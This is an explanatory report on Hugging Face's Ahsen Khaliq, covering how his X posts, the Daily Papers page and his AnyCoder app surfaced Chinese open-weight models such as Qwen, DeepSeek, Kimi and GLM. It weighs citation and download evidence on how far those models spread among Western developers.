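# Ahsen Khaliq and the spread of Chinese open-weight AI models and papers

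## Who is Ahsen Khaliq, and how do his posts and Daily Papers work?

Ahsen Khaliq, who goes by AK, works at Hugging Face, the American company whose website hosts most public AI models, datasets and demos. In July 2025 VentureBeat gave his job title as "ML Growth Lead" (ML stands for machine learning). People outside the company know him mainly for sharing other people's research. He posts links to new AI papers on X as @_akhaliq, and he is the main curator of Daily Papers, a page on the Hugging Face site that lists new papers every weekday and ranks them by users' votes. He also builds demo apps, including AnyCoder, which writes web apps from a plain-English description.

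Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team offer many of their models as free downloads, and Western developers have widely adopted them. Some of those developers may have found the models through Khaliq's feeds. How much credit he can take for the adoption depends partly on who puts a paper on the Daily Papers page and what a reader can do after clicking on it.

### The X account

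To test whether posts on X raise a paper's citations, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for people who regularly share new preprints (papers put online before peer review), have a large audience and do not focus on promoting themselves. They found two, Khaliq and Aran Komatsuzaki. In their dataset, which runs from December 2018 to October 2023, Khaliq shared 9,171 different papers, about five a day, while Komatsuzaki shared 1,273. Khaliq also shared 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki picked.

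Both accounts posted half of their papers on X within 24 hours of the papers reaching arXiv, the free archive where most AI researchers post preprints, and 95% within a week. Nobody can check the results of five papers a day at that speed, and Khaliq doesn't claim to in his posts. In 2024, his posts as akhaliq on Hugging Face's own social feed usually contained only a paper's title, a link to its page on the site and its abstract. He used the same format for Microsoft's Phi-3 and Apple's OpenELM as for papers from small academic groups.

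By mid-2026 his X posts contained even less. Copies on traeai, an aggregator that summarises posts in Chinese, show him giving a paper's title in one post and the word "paper:" with a link in another. In its note on one of them, traeai criticises the lack of detail. So a reader can learn from a Khaliq post that a paper exists and that he thought it worth sharing, but not whether the paper is right.

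A reliable, dated count of his followers on X would help in judging his reach, but one is hard to find. Weissburg and colleagues required a large audience for inclusion in their study, so he had one by 2023. That doesn't establish how many of his followers were Western developers, or how many ever download a model.

### One paper's route

An Yang and 59 co-authors posted *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models from Alibaba, to arXiv on Wednesday 14 May 2025. Once a paper is on arXiv, a user can request a page for it on Hugging Face. The site also creates a page automatically when somebody puts the paper's arXiv link in a model card, the file that describes a model. Hugging Face calls this indexing, and it doesn't put the paper on Daily Papers.

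A paper appears in Daily Papers only if somebody submits it. On Monday 19 May, a user named Chujie Zheng, not Khaliq, submitted the Qwen3 report. It became the "#1 Paper of the day", with a label linking it to Qwen's own account on the site. Khaliq may also have posted the report on X, but the paper page lists only the submitter and not posts on other sites, so it doesn't show what effect a post by him had. When he posts a paper, he sends readers either to arXiv or directly to the paper page.

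Beside the abstract, the paper page links to models, datasets and Spaces that readers can use. Spaces are demo apps that run in a browser. Hugging Face opened Spaces in October 2021 so that people could try a model without running any code. Developers often build Spaces with Gradio, a library for putting a simple web interface on a model. Gradio's team lead, Abubakar Abid, described its move into Hugging Face on Practical AI's *Quick, beautiful web UIs for ML apps*. Khaliq used Gradio for AnyCoder.

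A stored copy of the page for *Qwen3 Technical Report* links to more than 1,000 models, 2,005 Spaces and 45 users' collections. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Pages*, the site's software looks for an arXiv link in each model card and connects the model to the paper if it finds one. Anybody who fine-tunes or compresses Qwen3 and leaves the link in the card adds one to the model count. The count therefore measures what other people have built and labelled, not how many models Alibaba has made, and it leaves out everyone who downloaded Qwen3 and published nothing.

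The paper on DeepSeek's R1 model, which reached arXiv on 22 January 2025, has a similar page. In one copy of that page, *DeepSeek-R1* had links to 329 models, 10 datasets and 2,627 Spaces (demo apps). A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 gives the paper 454 upvotes. There were nearly six Spaces for every upvote, which suggests that upvotes reflect only a small part of the interest in a major release.

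### Who picks and who ranks

Daily Papers was running by 5 May 2023, the date on early entries in two datasets of its listings, Hugging Face's *daily papers popularity* and *community science paper*. Hugging Face (2024) counted more than 3,700 papers in the year to September 2024, and Hugging Face (2025) put the total since launch at over 10,000 by November 2025. In *Who Powers Open-Source AI Research?*, Wolf and Ríos (2026) counted 6,524 papers for 2025. That averages about 18 a day, more than three times the rate at which Khaliq was posting papers on X up to 2023.

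Khaliq doesn't have to choose every paper himself. Any user who has "claimed" a paper, which requires Hugging Face to confirm them as one of its authors, can submit papers, including other people's. In 2024 kramp (2024), a Hugging Face employee, opened a feedback thread explaining how to submit a paper "like @akhaliq" within seven days of its publication. The limit is now 14 days after a paper appears on arXiv, according to Hugging Face instructions for AI agents reproduced in skills.sh's *huggingface-papers* (2026). Since 2025 users have also been able to submit in the name of an organisation, so a laboratory can submit its own report under its own name without waiting for Khaliq to notice it.

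Khaliq seems to have wanted authors to submit papers directly. A forum thread started by kev95 (2025) includes a January 2025 request for a software command that would let them do so. The request came from Niels Rogge, a Hugging Face engineer, and AK391, Khaliq's GitHub username.

None of this amounts to peer review. In 2024, a user called AIRobotZ asked whether authors could post a paper without any official check, and how anyone could then be sure of its quality. The reply listed two conditions: the author had to have claimed an earlier paper, and the new paper had to have been published within the past week. It mentioned no check on the science. When staff step in, they mostly do clerical work. They verify claims of authorship, and in March 2026 a staff member manually submitted a paper for an author who kept getting an error message. In July 2026, another author, Lance1573, could not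 understand why a paper with a page, a linked dataset and several upvotes had never appeared on Daily Papers, and was first asked whether anyone had submitted it.

People vote on papers after they appear on the page, so votes determine a paper's rank for the day but not whether it is included. Vote counts can vary widely. In a copy of Hugging Face's papers feed for 27 August 2026, one paper on AI agents in a simulated Hong Kong had 70 upvotes, another on training a small model cheaply had 1, and a paper co-authored by the well-known researcher Yann LeCun had none. Some of those counts will have risen later. Hugging Face's two guides to the page don't bar votes from an author's colleagues, so a paper with a large team, such as a report with 60 authors, may rank first partly because of the team's size.

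Khaliq chooses what goes on his X account, and he can submit papers to Daily Papers like any other qualified user. In June 2026, the page's heading still credited the selection to "AK and the research community", and Wolf and Ríos describe him as its primary curator. Neither they nor Hugging Face's guides give the share of listings that he submits himself. "Main curator" fairly describes his public role, but without that figure it is a poor basis for crediting him with any particular listing.

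The page's audience is also uncertain. Hugging Face reported more than 12,000 email subscribers in September 2024. When it updated the guide in November 2025, it gave a new paper count but removed the subscriber count. Twelve thousand is small compared with the number of software developers, but it excludes people who visit the page without subscribing. Subscribers to a daily list of AI papers are also probably more likely than most people to try a new model.

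### What a reader can do with open weights

In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters other people can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. Qwen3 is an example. *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1* reports that Alibaba allows free commercial use under the Apache 2.0 licence but has not disclosed the data it used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. The Tsinghua University group behind Puro-2B, the cheaply trained small model with one upvote in August 2026, released much more, publishing its data and training code along with the weights so that others could rerun the whole process.

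For most developers the weights are enough. To use a closed model, a reader has to open an account with its owner, pay for each use and accept whatever changes the owner makes. A reader who follows a link to an open-weight model can download it the same day, run it on a private machine, retrain it on company data and publish the result. In R1's model card, a copy of which is hosted by Modular, DeepSeek permits commercial use, modification and distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. DeepSeek also did some distillation itself. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) released R1 with six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and on Llama, from the American company Meta.

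A model's size limits how many readers can run it after following a link. Qwen3 comes in versions from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. At the common storage size of two bytes per parameter, the smallest takes up a little over a gigabyte and runs on an ordinary laptop, while the largest takes up about 470 gigabytes and needs a rack of specialised chips. Readers without such hardware can try the model in a Space or rent it from a company that runs it.

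Institutions can move quickly too. Unity is a computing cluster for American university researchers. Its *DeepSeek* records that the cluster's operators downloaded 16 DeepSeek models from Hugging Face on 10 February 2025, 19 days after the R1 paper reached arXiv. It does not show how they heard of the models, but R1 had been front-page news for two weeks by then, so they hardly needed Khaliq's posts to learn about it.

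Four Chinese developers matter most to this story, and Khaliq had models from all of them on AnyCoder's menu by July 2025.

- Qwen is the model family of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company.
- DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became widely known in the West with R1, which it trained to reason at length before answering and which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests.
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models and released Kimi K2 in July 2025.
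- Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and now calls itself Z.ai, makes the GLM models.

### What Hugging Face gains

Khaliq's employer, Hugging Face, has a commercial stake in his posts and Daily Papers. It sells services to organisations that keep their models and data on its site. According to a headline on its blog, it has a multi-million-dollar deal to supply private storage to Arcee, an American AI laboratory. These services become easier to sell as more researchers and developers treat the site as the normal place to find a model.

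Hugging Face deliberately tries to bring models and datasets to its site. *How I automate my own job at Hugging Face using agents* (Rogge, 2026) describes a system that finds new papers, then writes to their authors through GitHub and encourages them to move their models and datasets to Hugging Face. The PaddleOCR models, text-recognition software from the Chinese company Baidu, came to the site as a result. Daily Papers also encourages such moves, since a listing gives authors a reason to put their models where the paper page can link to them. Papers with Code, once a separate site that matched papers to software, now redirects to Hugging Face's list of trending papers.

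Khaliq's job title includes the word "growth", and his posts bring visitors to Hugging Face, whatever other reasons he has for writing them. His profile on the site lists him as a member of Alibaba's Qwen organisation account, along with dozens of others for conferences, research groups and Hugging Face's own projects. Membership can give a user access to an organisation's pages, but it isn't evidence that Alibaba pays him or has any say over his posts.

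Hugging Face benefits as much from a download of a Chinese model such as Qwen as from a download of an American one such as Llama, but only developers who release their weights can supply those downloads. If Chinese laboratories publish their best models while American ones keep theirs closed, a company that wants more good models on its site will end up promoting many Chinese ones. Alibaba also has its own hosting site, ModelScope, and released Qwen3 on both ModelScope and Hugging Face, which gives Hugging Face a further reason to attract Western developers to its copy first.

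## What has he shared from Chinese labs?

Khaliq's public record includes dated items on DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi K2. For Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, the best evidence is his apps, which offered these models to users. Dated posts by him announcing Qwen or GLM releases are hard to find. He has very probably written some, because he shared about five papers a day and Alibaba and Zhipu are two of the most active laboratories in the field.

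### Posts on DeepSeek and Kimi

Old posts on X are hard to search, so the most useful dated record is AI News (2025), a newsletter that summarises discussions on Reddit, Discord and a few hundred X accounts. It usually puts the poster's handle beside each item drawn from X. Five items from 2025 carry Khaliq's handle and are each about a specific model.

| Issue | Developer | What Khaliq shared |
|---|---|---|
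| AI News, 17–20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | The small models distilled from R1, with the claim that one built on Qwen beat OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| AI News, about the end of January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1's availability through ai-gradio, his software package |
| AI News, 10–11 July 2025 | Microsoft | The release of Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning |
| AI News, 11–14 July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2's first place on Hugging Face's trending list |
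| AI News, 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek | The addition of DeepSeek-V3.1 to AnyCoder |

These are paraphrases, not Khaliq's own words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, wrote the first recap, and the newsletter credits the ai-gradio item jointly to Khaliq and two other people. The items still show what kind of thing he passes on. The comparison with GPT-4o was DeepSeek's own. The Kimi K2 item reports how popular the model was on his employer's site, and the Phi item repeats that Microsoft's model is light and reasons better than its predecessor.

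None of the five posts mentions a test he ran himself or a reservation about the model. His posts about papers are equally bare. Other people in the same issues gave their opinions more freely. In AI News's July recap, one user called Kimi K2 "incredible", while a Reddit commenter complained that it made numerous errors when asked for a simple Gradio interface of 30 or 40 lines. Khaliq shows his judgement mostly through what he chooses to share. Repeating a developer's flattering benchmark result without comment is a mild endorsement, and he did this for Microsoft as well as DeepSeek.

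He was also one of many people posting about these models. DeepSeek announced R1 from its own account, and the January recap cites several other people on its scores and training. On the day Kimi K2 came out, AI News' *MuonClip is all you need?* (2025) credited its items on the model to other accounts and cited Khaliq only for the Microsoft release. He may still have posted about K2 that day, since the newsletter picks highlights from 449 accounts and leaves out most posts.

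AI News also keeps a page of issues tagged with his handle, but the tags apply to whole issues, so they don't show which models he promoted. A December 2025 issue that covers GLM-4.6V is tagged with his name and those of more than a dozen other people and companies, and it also covers a model from Jina AI, a mathematics system and a conference. Another tagged issue covers Mistral 3, from the French company Mistral, along with models from Apple and Runway, and he could have posted about any of them. The page also omits both of the July 2025 issues in the table, although both cite him, so a missing tag is weak evidence that an issue doesn't cite him.

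### From ai-gradio to AnyCoder

His apps are a firmer record than his posts because a model is either included in an app or not. The earlier of the two projects, ai-gradio, is a package that lets developers build a chat page for a model with a few lines of code. The description on the *ai-gradio* page of PyPI, the main public index of Python software, covers DeepSeek V3 but not R1, which dates it to about the start of 2025. It lists eleven Qwen models and three from DeepSeek. Most of the other providers are American, and the opening sentence mentions OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but no Chinese company.

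The ai-gradio package had a "coder" mode that turned a written description into a web app and displayed the result as it went, much as AnyCoder does. Its worked example used Google's Gemini, a closed model, but when Khaliq launched AnyCoder about half a year later, he built the launch around Kimi K2.

VentureBeat covered that launch in July 2025, a week after Moonshot released the model. Khaliq told its reporter that AnyCoder was a "free open source vibe coding app". Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and letting a model write it. He built the app as a personal project, and it was one of the first of its kind to support K2. A user types a request or uploads a picture of a design, watches the page being built in a preview pane, and can then publish it as a new Space with one click. The app can also copy the content of an existing website and give it a new layout.

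A browser app was especially useful for K2 because the model is too large to fit in an ordinary laptop's memory. It has a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion at a time. Unsloth, a company that compresses other developers' models, reduced it to 245 gigabytes, according to AI News, but that is still far too large. With AnyCoder, Western developers could try K2 without renting a machine or opening an account with Moonshot.

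Users could switch to other models from a drop-down menu. VentureBeat listed eight:

- Kimi K2, from Moonshot
- DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1
- ERNIE-4.5-VL, from Baidu, which handled uploaded images
- MiniMax M1, from the Shanghai company MiniMax
- Qwen3-235B-A22B, from Alibaba
- GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, from Zhipu
- SmolLM3-3B, from Hugging Face

Seven of the eight models VentureBeat listed are Chinese. The eighth is a very small model made by Khaliq's employer. VentureBeat introduced the list with "including", so there may have been others.

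By early 2026 the app's published model list was entirely Chinese. Hugging Face's *AnyCoder*, a copy of the app's README (the file that describes a project to its users), lists 13 models: five versions of GLM, three of MiniMax, two of Kimi, two of DeepSeek and one of Qwen. The copy includes a change by Khaliq labelled "update model list". It has no date, but it lists GLM-5, which Zhipu released on 11 February 2026, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), so the list is probably no older than that.

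The same file also has settings for American and European models. A developer who runs a copy of the app can enter a key for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for Mistral, or for Poe, a service that offers OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude. AnyCoder therefore supported models from outside China, although its list had only Chinese ones. The difference is partly technical, because every entry on the list is the name of a model stored on Hugging Face. Closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude aren't stored there, so Khaliq could not have listed them in that form.

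That explanation doesn't cover Mistral, which does release weights. AI News reported that Mistral Large 3 came out under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, ranked sixth among open models in early tests and did well at coding. Khaliq's list from a couple of months later has no Mistral model, but it still includes DeepSeek V3 and R1, both already more than a year old. It also lacks DeepSeek-V3.1, which he had added to the app in August 2025. He probably added new releases as they attracted attention and tidied the list only occasionally, since a strict ranking of the best open models or a complete inventory of the app would look different.

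The number of people who chose a Chinese model in AnyCoder is unknown. Neither VentureBeat nor the README gives user numbers, either in total or by model.

### Chinese labs on Daily Papers

Daily Papers is a less clear record of Khaliq's choices, since other people submit papers and users' votes rank them. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (February 2026) reports that the site's most popular papers come largely from Chinese organisations, and names ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), DeepSeek, Tencent and Qwen.

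The article bases this on a chart, gives no percentages in its text and doesn't define "popular", though it probably means upvotes. If so, the finding covers only the most upvoted papers and reflects the preferences of people who vote. Labs with many followers have an advantage in such votes, and the same article reports that DeepSeek is the most followed organisation on Hugging Face and Qwen the fourth. Chinese labs could dominate the most upvoted papers while supplying a much smaller share of all the papers listed.

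Wolf and Ríos, writers for AI World, a site that tracks the industry, looked at the papers featured in 2025 and found references to 9,154 different models and 3,206 datasets. They ranked the 20 organisations with the most references. OpenMed, a medical AI project, came first with 10.4%, followed by Qwen and Unsloth with 9.7% each. The chip company Nvidia had 8.5%, and OpenGVLab, a computer-vision group in Shanghai, had 7.5%.

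Qwen's 9.7% is its share of the references to those 20 organisations, not a share of papers, and it doesn't measure who wrote the papers. Google came 20th, with 56 references to its models, and Microsoft didn't make the list. Both companies publish a lot of AI research, so a low score can't mean that their papers were missing from the page.

Wolf and Ríos also don't explain their method, so it is unclear what counts as a reference. They write as though researchers had cited the models in their papers. Unsloth's high position would then be surprising, because researchers have little reason to cite a compressed copy of a model when they could cite the original. But Unsloth repackages hundreds of models and may carry over the arXiv links in the original model cards, which Hugging Face uses to match models to papers. In that case, the count would measure how many related models people had uploaded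 rather than how many papers had used them.

If the count worked that way, the figure could understate Qwen's presence, because a compressed Qwen model uploaded by Unsloth would count for Unsloth. Either way, the ranking is decent evidence that other people often build on Qwen. It doesn't show what fraction of Daily Papers comes from Chinese labs, and neither Hugging Face nor AI World gives that fraction in these articles.

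### Does he favour Chinese work?

Chinese institutions now produce so much AI research, and so many of the strongest open-weight models, that anyone who shares new work as often as Khaliq does will share a lot of theirs. He probably doesn't choose their work because it is Chinese.

The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main AI conferences, was held in Rio de Janeiro in 2026. In *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, Ling reported on computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy's analysis of more than 5,000 papers accepted that year. Among the 50 institutions that contributed most, mainland China accounted for about 44%, the United States for about 32% and Hong Kong for 7.7%. Tsinghua University had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

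A feed that mirrored that conference would therefore carry more papers from mainland China than from the United States. The comparison is rough, since it leaves out smaller institutions and a conference selects papers differently from a person on X. It also lacks a count of Khaliq's recent posts by country. The existing data stop in 2023, when the papers he shared came more often from American institutions. If he had a long-standing preference for Chinese work, it should have appeared in those data.

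For models, the Chinese share of good open releases was higher still by the summer of 2025. Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog on language models, wrote on 30 July that it had become "undeniable" that the best open-weight models came from Chinese laboratories (Willison, 2025). He listed nine released that month, six from Qwen, two from Z.ai and one from Moonshot, and judged them well ahead of the open models from Mistral, Google and Meta. Eight of the nine came out after 20 July, so Khaliq had chosen a mostly Chinese menu before most of them were released.

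Hugging Face users also favored Chinese models. According to the company's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, new Chinese models were consistently the most liked and most downloaded each week. Hugging Face labels some popular derivative models by the country of the original, so a Western developer's version of Qwen can count as Chinese, which somewhat overstates the popularity of Chinese models. Even so, someone who posts about whatever is trending on the site, as Khaliq did with Kimi K2, will often post about Chinese models.

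AnyCoder's list is the best evidence for a preference, since all 13 of its models are Chinese. But the evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because the models come from only five developers, and once Khaliq had included GLM it was natural to add its next version. If he had picked five developers at random from a pool that was half Chinese, all five would be Chinese about 3% of the time. If four-fifths of the pool were Chinese, which is closer to Willison's picture of July 2025, it would happen about a third of the time. The probability therefore depends heavily on which developers one thinks deserved consideration, and Mistral's absence suggests that Khaliq considered a narrow pool.

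He shared Microsoft's newer Phi model the week Kimi K2 appeared, and he had shared Microsoft and Apple models in 2024, which counts against a preference for Chinese labs. Anyone could download these models from Hugging Face, as they could Qwen, Kimi and GLM. A preference for open weights, which would suit his employer, explains his largely Chinese selection at least as well as a preference for Chinese labs does.

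His membership of Qwen's organisation account on Hugging Face adds little to the case for bias. Hugging Face also lists him as a member of "meta-private" and "gg-hf", whose names suggest work with Meta and Google. Someone whose job is to attract users to new models on the site would have reason to belong to all three.

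## Did his posts help Chinese models spread in the West?

Khaliq's posts may have helped a little, but there appears to be no published study of his effect on the use of any model, Chinese or otherwise. The closest evidence concerns citations of papers he shared up to October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models famous in the West. The models have since spread widely, and there are several good explanations that don't involve him.

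### Did sharing a paper raise its citations?

Weissburg and colleagues compared papers shared by Khaliq or Aran Komatsuzaki with similar papers that neither had shared. For each shared paper, they looked for others from the same year and publication venue, with a similar number of authors who had similar earlier citations and h-indexes. The h-index is a score that combines how much a researcher has published with how often others cite it. Among the candidates, they chose the paper whose title and abstract were closest in topic. They found matches for 6,890 of the papers Khaliq had shared, about three-quarters of the total.

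The papers Khaliq shared had a median of 24 citations, about 1.7 times the controls' median of 14. The "2-3 times" figure in the study's abstract better fits the papers Komatsuzaki shared (31 against 12, or 2.6 times).

Khaliq could produce a gap like that without influencing anybody if he were good at spotting papers that people would have cited anyway. To check, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference review scores for the 939 of 7,222 pairs where they could find them. The scores of shared papers and controls did not differ significantly.

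They also used the scores to correct for anything the matching had missed. They assumed that a post on X doesn't change the score a paper gets from reviewers. If shared papers score higher than controls, the difference must then come from something else, such as quality, and should come off the citation gap. The formula is:

Effect = E[Y − N, shared papers] − E[Y − N, controls]

Here Y is 1 if a paper's citations are above a chosen cutoff and 0 if not, N is defined the same way for its review score, and E is the average over the group. In an invented example, 60% of shared papers and 41% of controls beat the median for citations, a gap of 19 points. If 52% of shared papers and 48% of controls beat the median review score, the correction subtracts this 4-point gap and leaves an effect of 15 points.

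Before the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than controls to be in the top half for citations, 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The corrected effects were smaller but still statistically significant at every cutoff. All these estimates combine papers shared by the two curators, so none covers Khaliq's alone.

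The correction works only if hidden advantages raise review scores as much as they raise citations. A famous laboratory's name could easily raise citations more than scores, and Weissburg and colleagues could not control for institution because their data was incomplete.

Later work suggests that this omission matters. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a paper-recommendation tool on new papers from September and October 2026. An institution's citation record for its 2025 papers helped predict which new papers would reach the top tenth for early citations, even after allowing for the authors' own records. Papers from institutions with strong records were roughly 46% more likely to do so (a risk ratio of 1.46). The ratio fell to 1.31 with a finer adjustment for the institution's size.

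Khaliq can see which laboratory a paper comes from, and this may influence what he shares. Suppose 60% of the papers he shares come from institutions with strong records, compared with 30% of the controls. If papers from those institutions are 1.46 times as likely as others to reach the top tenth, his papers would reach it about 12% more often than the controls even if his posts had no effect. Adjusting for review scores might not remove that advantage. In Chen and colleagues' data, the relationship reversed when they looked at acceptance by top venues instead of citations.

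An experiment can avoid the problem by choosing at random what to post. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) did this in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. The eleven life scientists used their own accounts, which had between about 4,000 and 48,000 followers. For each post, they took five new papers from the same journal, posted about one chosen at random and used the other four as controls.

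Their 110 posts drew attention. In the five journals with daily figures, people downloaded the posted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the post and 2.6 times as often the day after. The gap then shrank and varied by journal. Three years later, the posted papers had 7% more citations in one index and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out gains of that size. Branch and colleagues estimated that they would have needed at least 330 posts to detect the 12% gain and 770 to detect the 7% gain.

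Other randomised trials had similar results. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, 89 papers that got one post each from the journal's account had no more citations or downloads than 88 that got none. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports more online attention for promoted papers but no significant gain in citations after a year.

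A 12% gain would lift a typical control paper in Weissburg and colleagues' data from 14 citations to about 16, not 24. Khaliq's effect could be larger, because AI researchers use X heavily and he had many more followers than the accounts in earlier studies. Even so, given the experiments, a good part of the gap probably comes from his choice of papers.

These findings are hard to apply to Chinese models. Weissburg and colleagues gave no separate estimate for Chinese papers, and from 2018 to 2021 Khaliq shared mainly American work even as China's share of AI preprints rose. Gaps in the data may partly explain the American majority, since many papers had no known affiliation and a researcher working abroad for an American company could count as American. Citations also don't measure adoption, because a developer can build a product on Qwen without ever citing a paper. Branch and colleagues'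 download figures are more relevant, but they cover journal articles about subjects such as fish and insects.

### How far have the models spread?

Estimates of the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads range from about a sixth to more than half. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 17.1%, and Hugging Face's spring 2026 report puts it at 41%. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) give their figure in the title of *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models out of 2.04 billion, or 56%.

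| Source | Chinese share | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | August 2024 to August 2025 | Models of all kinds less than a year old, with repeat downloads on the same day removed |
| Hugging Face | 41% | February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads on the site, with no method given in the text |
| Praas and colleagues | Over 45% | 2025 | The most downloaded recent models, with repeat downloads included |
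| Lambert and Brand | 56% | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models from leading developers, with automated downloads included |

Much of the gap between 17.1% and 41% probably comes from downloads that Longpre and colleagues credited to no country. They attributed 33.8% to users with no known affiliation and 23.8% to international or online groups. The largest developer on their list, with 16.4%, was the community account for LM Studio, an app for running models on a personal computer. That account repackages other developers' models, so a download of its copy of Qwen doesn't count as Chinese.

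The two estimates give China a similarly narrow lead over the United States. Longpre and colleagues put American developers' share at 15.8%, so Chinese models led by a ratio of 1.08 to 1. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, the American share in Hugging Face's figures was 36.5%, a ratio of 1.12 to 1. The gap is wider in Lambert and Brand's data, probably because they focus on language models, where Qwen is strongest, and because their data end later.

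Repeat downloads matter because software makes many of them. A company's testing system may download the same small model every time a programmer changes the code, while a bank that downloads a large model once and runs it for a year adds only one to the count. According to Lambert and Brand, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns that downloads don't directly measure how many people use a model.

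Making a derivative model, for example by fine-tuning Qwen, usually takes more effort than downloading a model. Lambert and Brand, who exclude simple format conversions, found that the share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, an article on a Stanford analysis, gives 63% for September 2025. Chinese models, especially Qwen, have become the usual starting point for people who adapt open-weight models.

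None of these figures shows where the users are, because a download from Shanghai counts the same as one from California. The best evidence on location comes from scientific papers. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned, then looked up where the first and last authors worked. The main comparison adjusts for date and research field, and it covers only papers that used a single family of models, because their authors had to choose one family over the others.

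Among papers with no visible link to China, the adjusted share of Chinese open-weight models grew from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2026. That was still about a quarter of their 37.1% share among papers with a Chinese affiliation. Other open-weight models had an 18.5% share among the papers with no visible link to China, twice that of Chinese models.

The 9.2% includes countries such as Japan, India and Brazil, so it isn't a purely Western figure. It also describes scientists, who may choose models differently from companies. The figure may be too low, because Dunivin could find a country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen, compared with 77.1% of all the single-family papers, so Qwen papers dropped out of the analysis more often.

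A count of derivative models by their makers' location would be more informative about developers. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports such a count from a South Korean think tank. Of the 1,845 models that accounts in South Korea published from January to August 2026, 49.3% were based on Chinese models. A similar count for the United States or Europe is hard to find. The evidence for American companies is mostly individual examples. The coding tool Cursor, for instance, fine-tuned a large Chinese model to make its Composer model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Two US House committee chairs named other examples in November 2026.

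### Why did developers choose them?

Developers chose open weights over closed models, and Chinese open weights over Western ones. Price mostly helps explain the first choice. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on Hugging Face's autumn report. The story also reports that GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in one test of web page design. On broader rankings, leading open models catch up with closed ones after two to five months, a delay that a company would accept for many jobs at a tenth of the price. But price does little to explain why developers would pick Qwen over Meta's Llama, since both are free to download.

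Performance explains that better. On Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, according to Lambert and Brand. Cumulative downloads of Chinese models passed the American total in late July 2025. We would expect that order if developers were following quality, though cumulative totals are slow to reflect changes in what people download.

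Licences made the switch easier. In July 2025 Willison noted that Qwen's models were all under Apache 2.0 and Zhipu's were under the similarly permissive MIT licence, but he called Kimi K2's modified MIT licence "janky". Permissive licences aren't enough on their own. Mistral has also released models under Apache 2.0, yet Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% two years later.

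Qwen's range of model sizes probably explains much of its lead over other Chinese developers. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, and Qwen has 44% of those downloads. Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu are known mainly for very large models and have a small fraction of Qwen's downloads. Yet these three companies made most of the models on AnyCoder's early 2026 list. The models Khaliq featured most were therefore not the most downloaded, which is mild evidence against giving him much credit.

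Companies that can't run a large model themselves can rent it. Willison wrote that providers other than the Chinese labs increasingly offered the labs' larger models, which can let Western customers use them without sending data to China. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests on the American hosting platform Vercel in June 2026. Customers who rent models may never download anything from Hugging Face, and they depend more on what their cloud company offers than on what Khaliq posts.

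News coverage of R1 in January 2025 reached far more people than any feed of AI papers. President Trump called the model a "wake-up call". By Longpre and colleagues' count, R1 got more downloads than any other model released in the year to August 2025. But news coverage of R1 can't fully explain the spread of Chinese models, because Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise among developers of derivative models to Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released four months before R1.

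The timing of uptake is mixed evidence on Khaliq's role. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a post can have the most effect on launch day. But a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research shows that people added Qwen derivatives at a steady 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026. Popularity and use also differ. Only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Khaliq mostly shares new releases, and no model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August.

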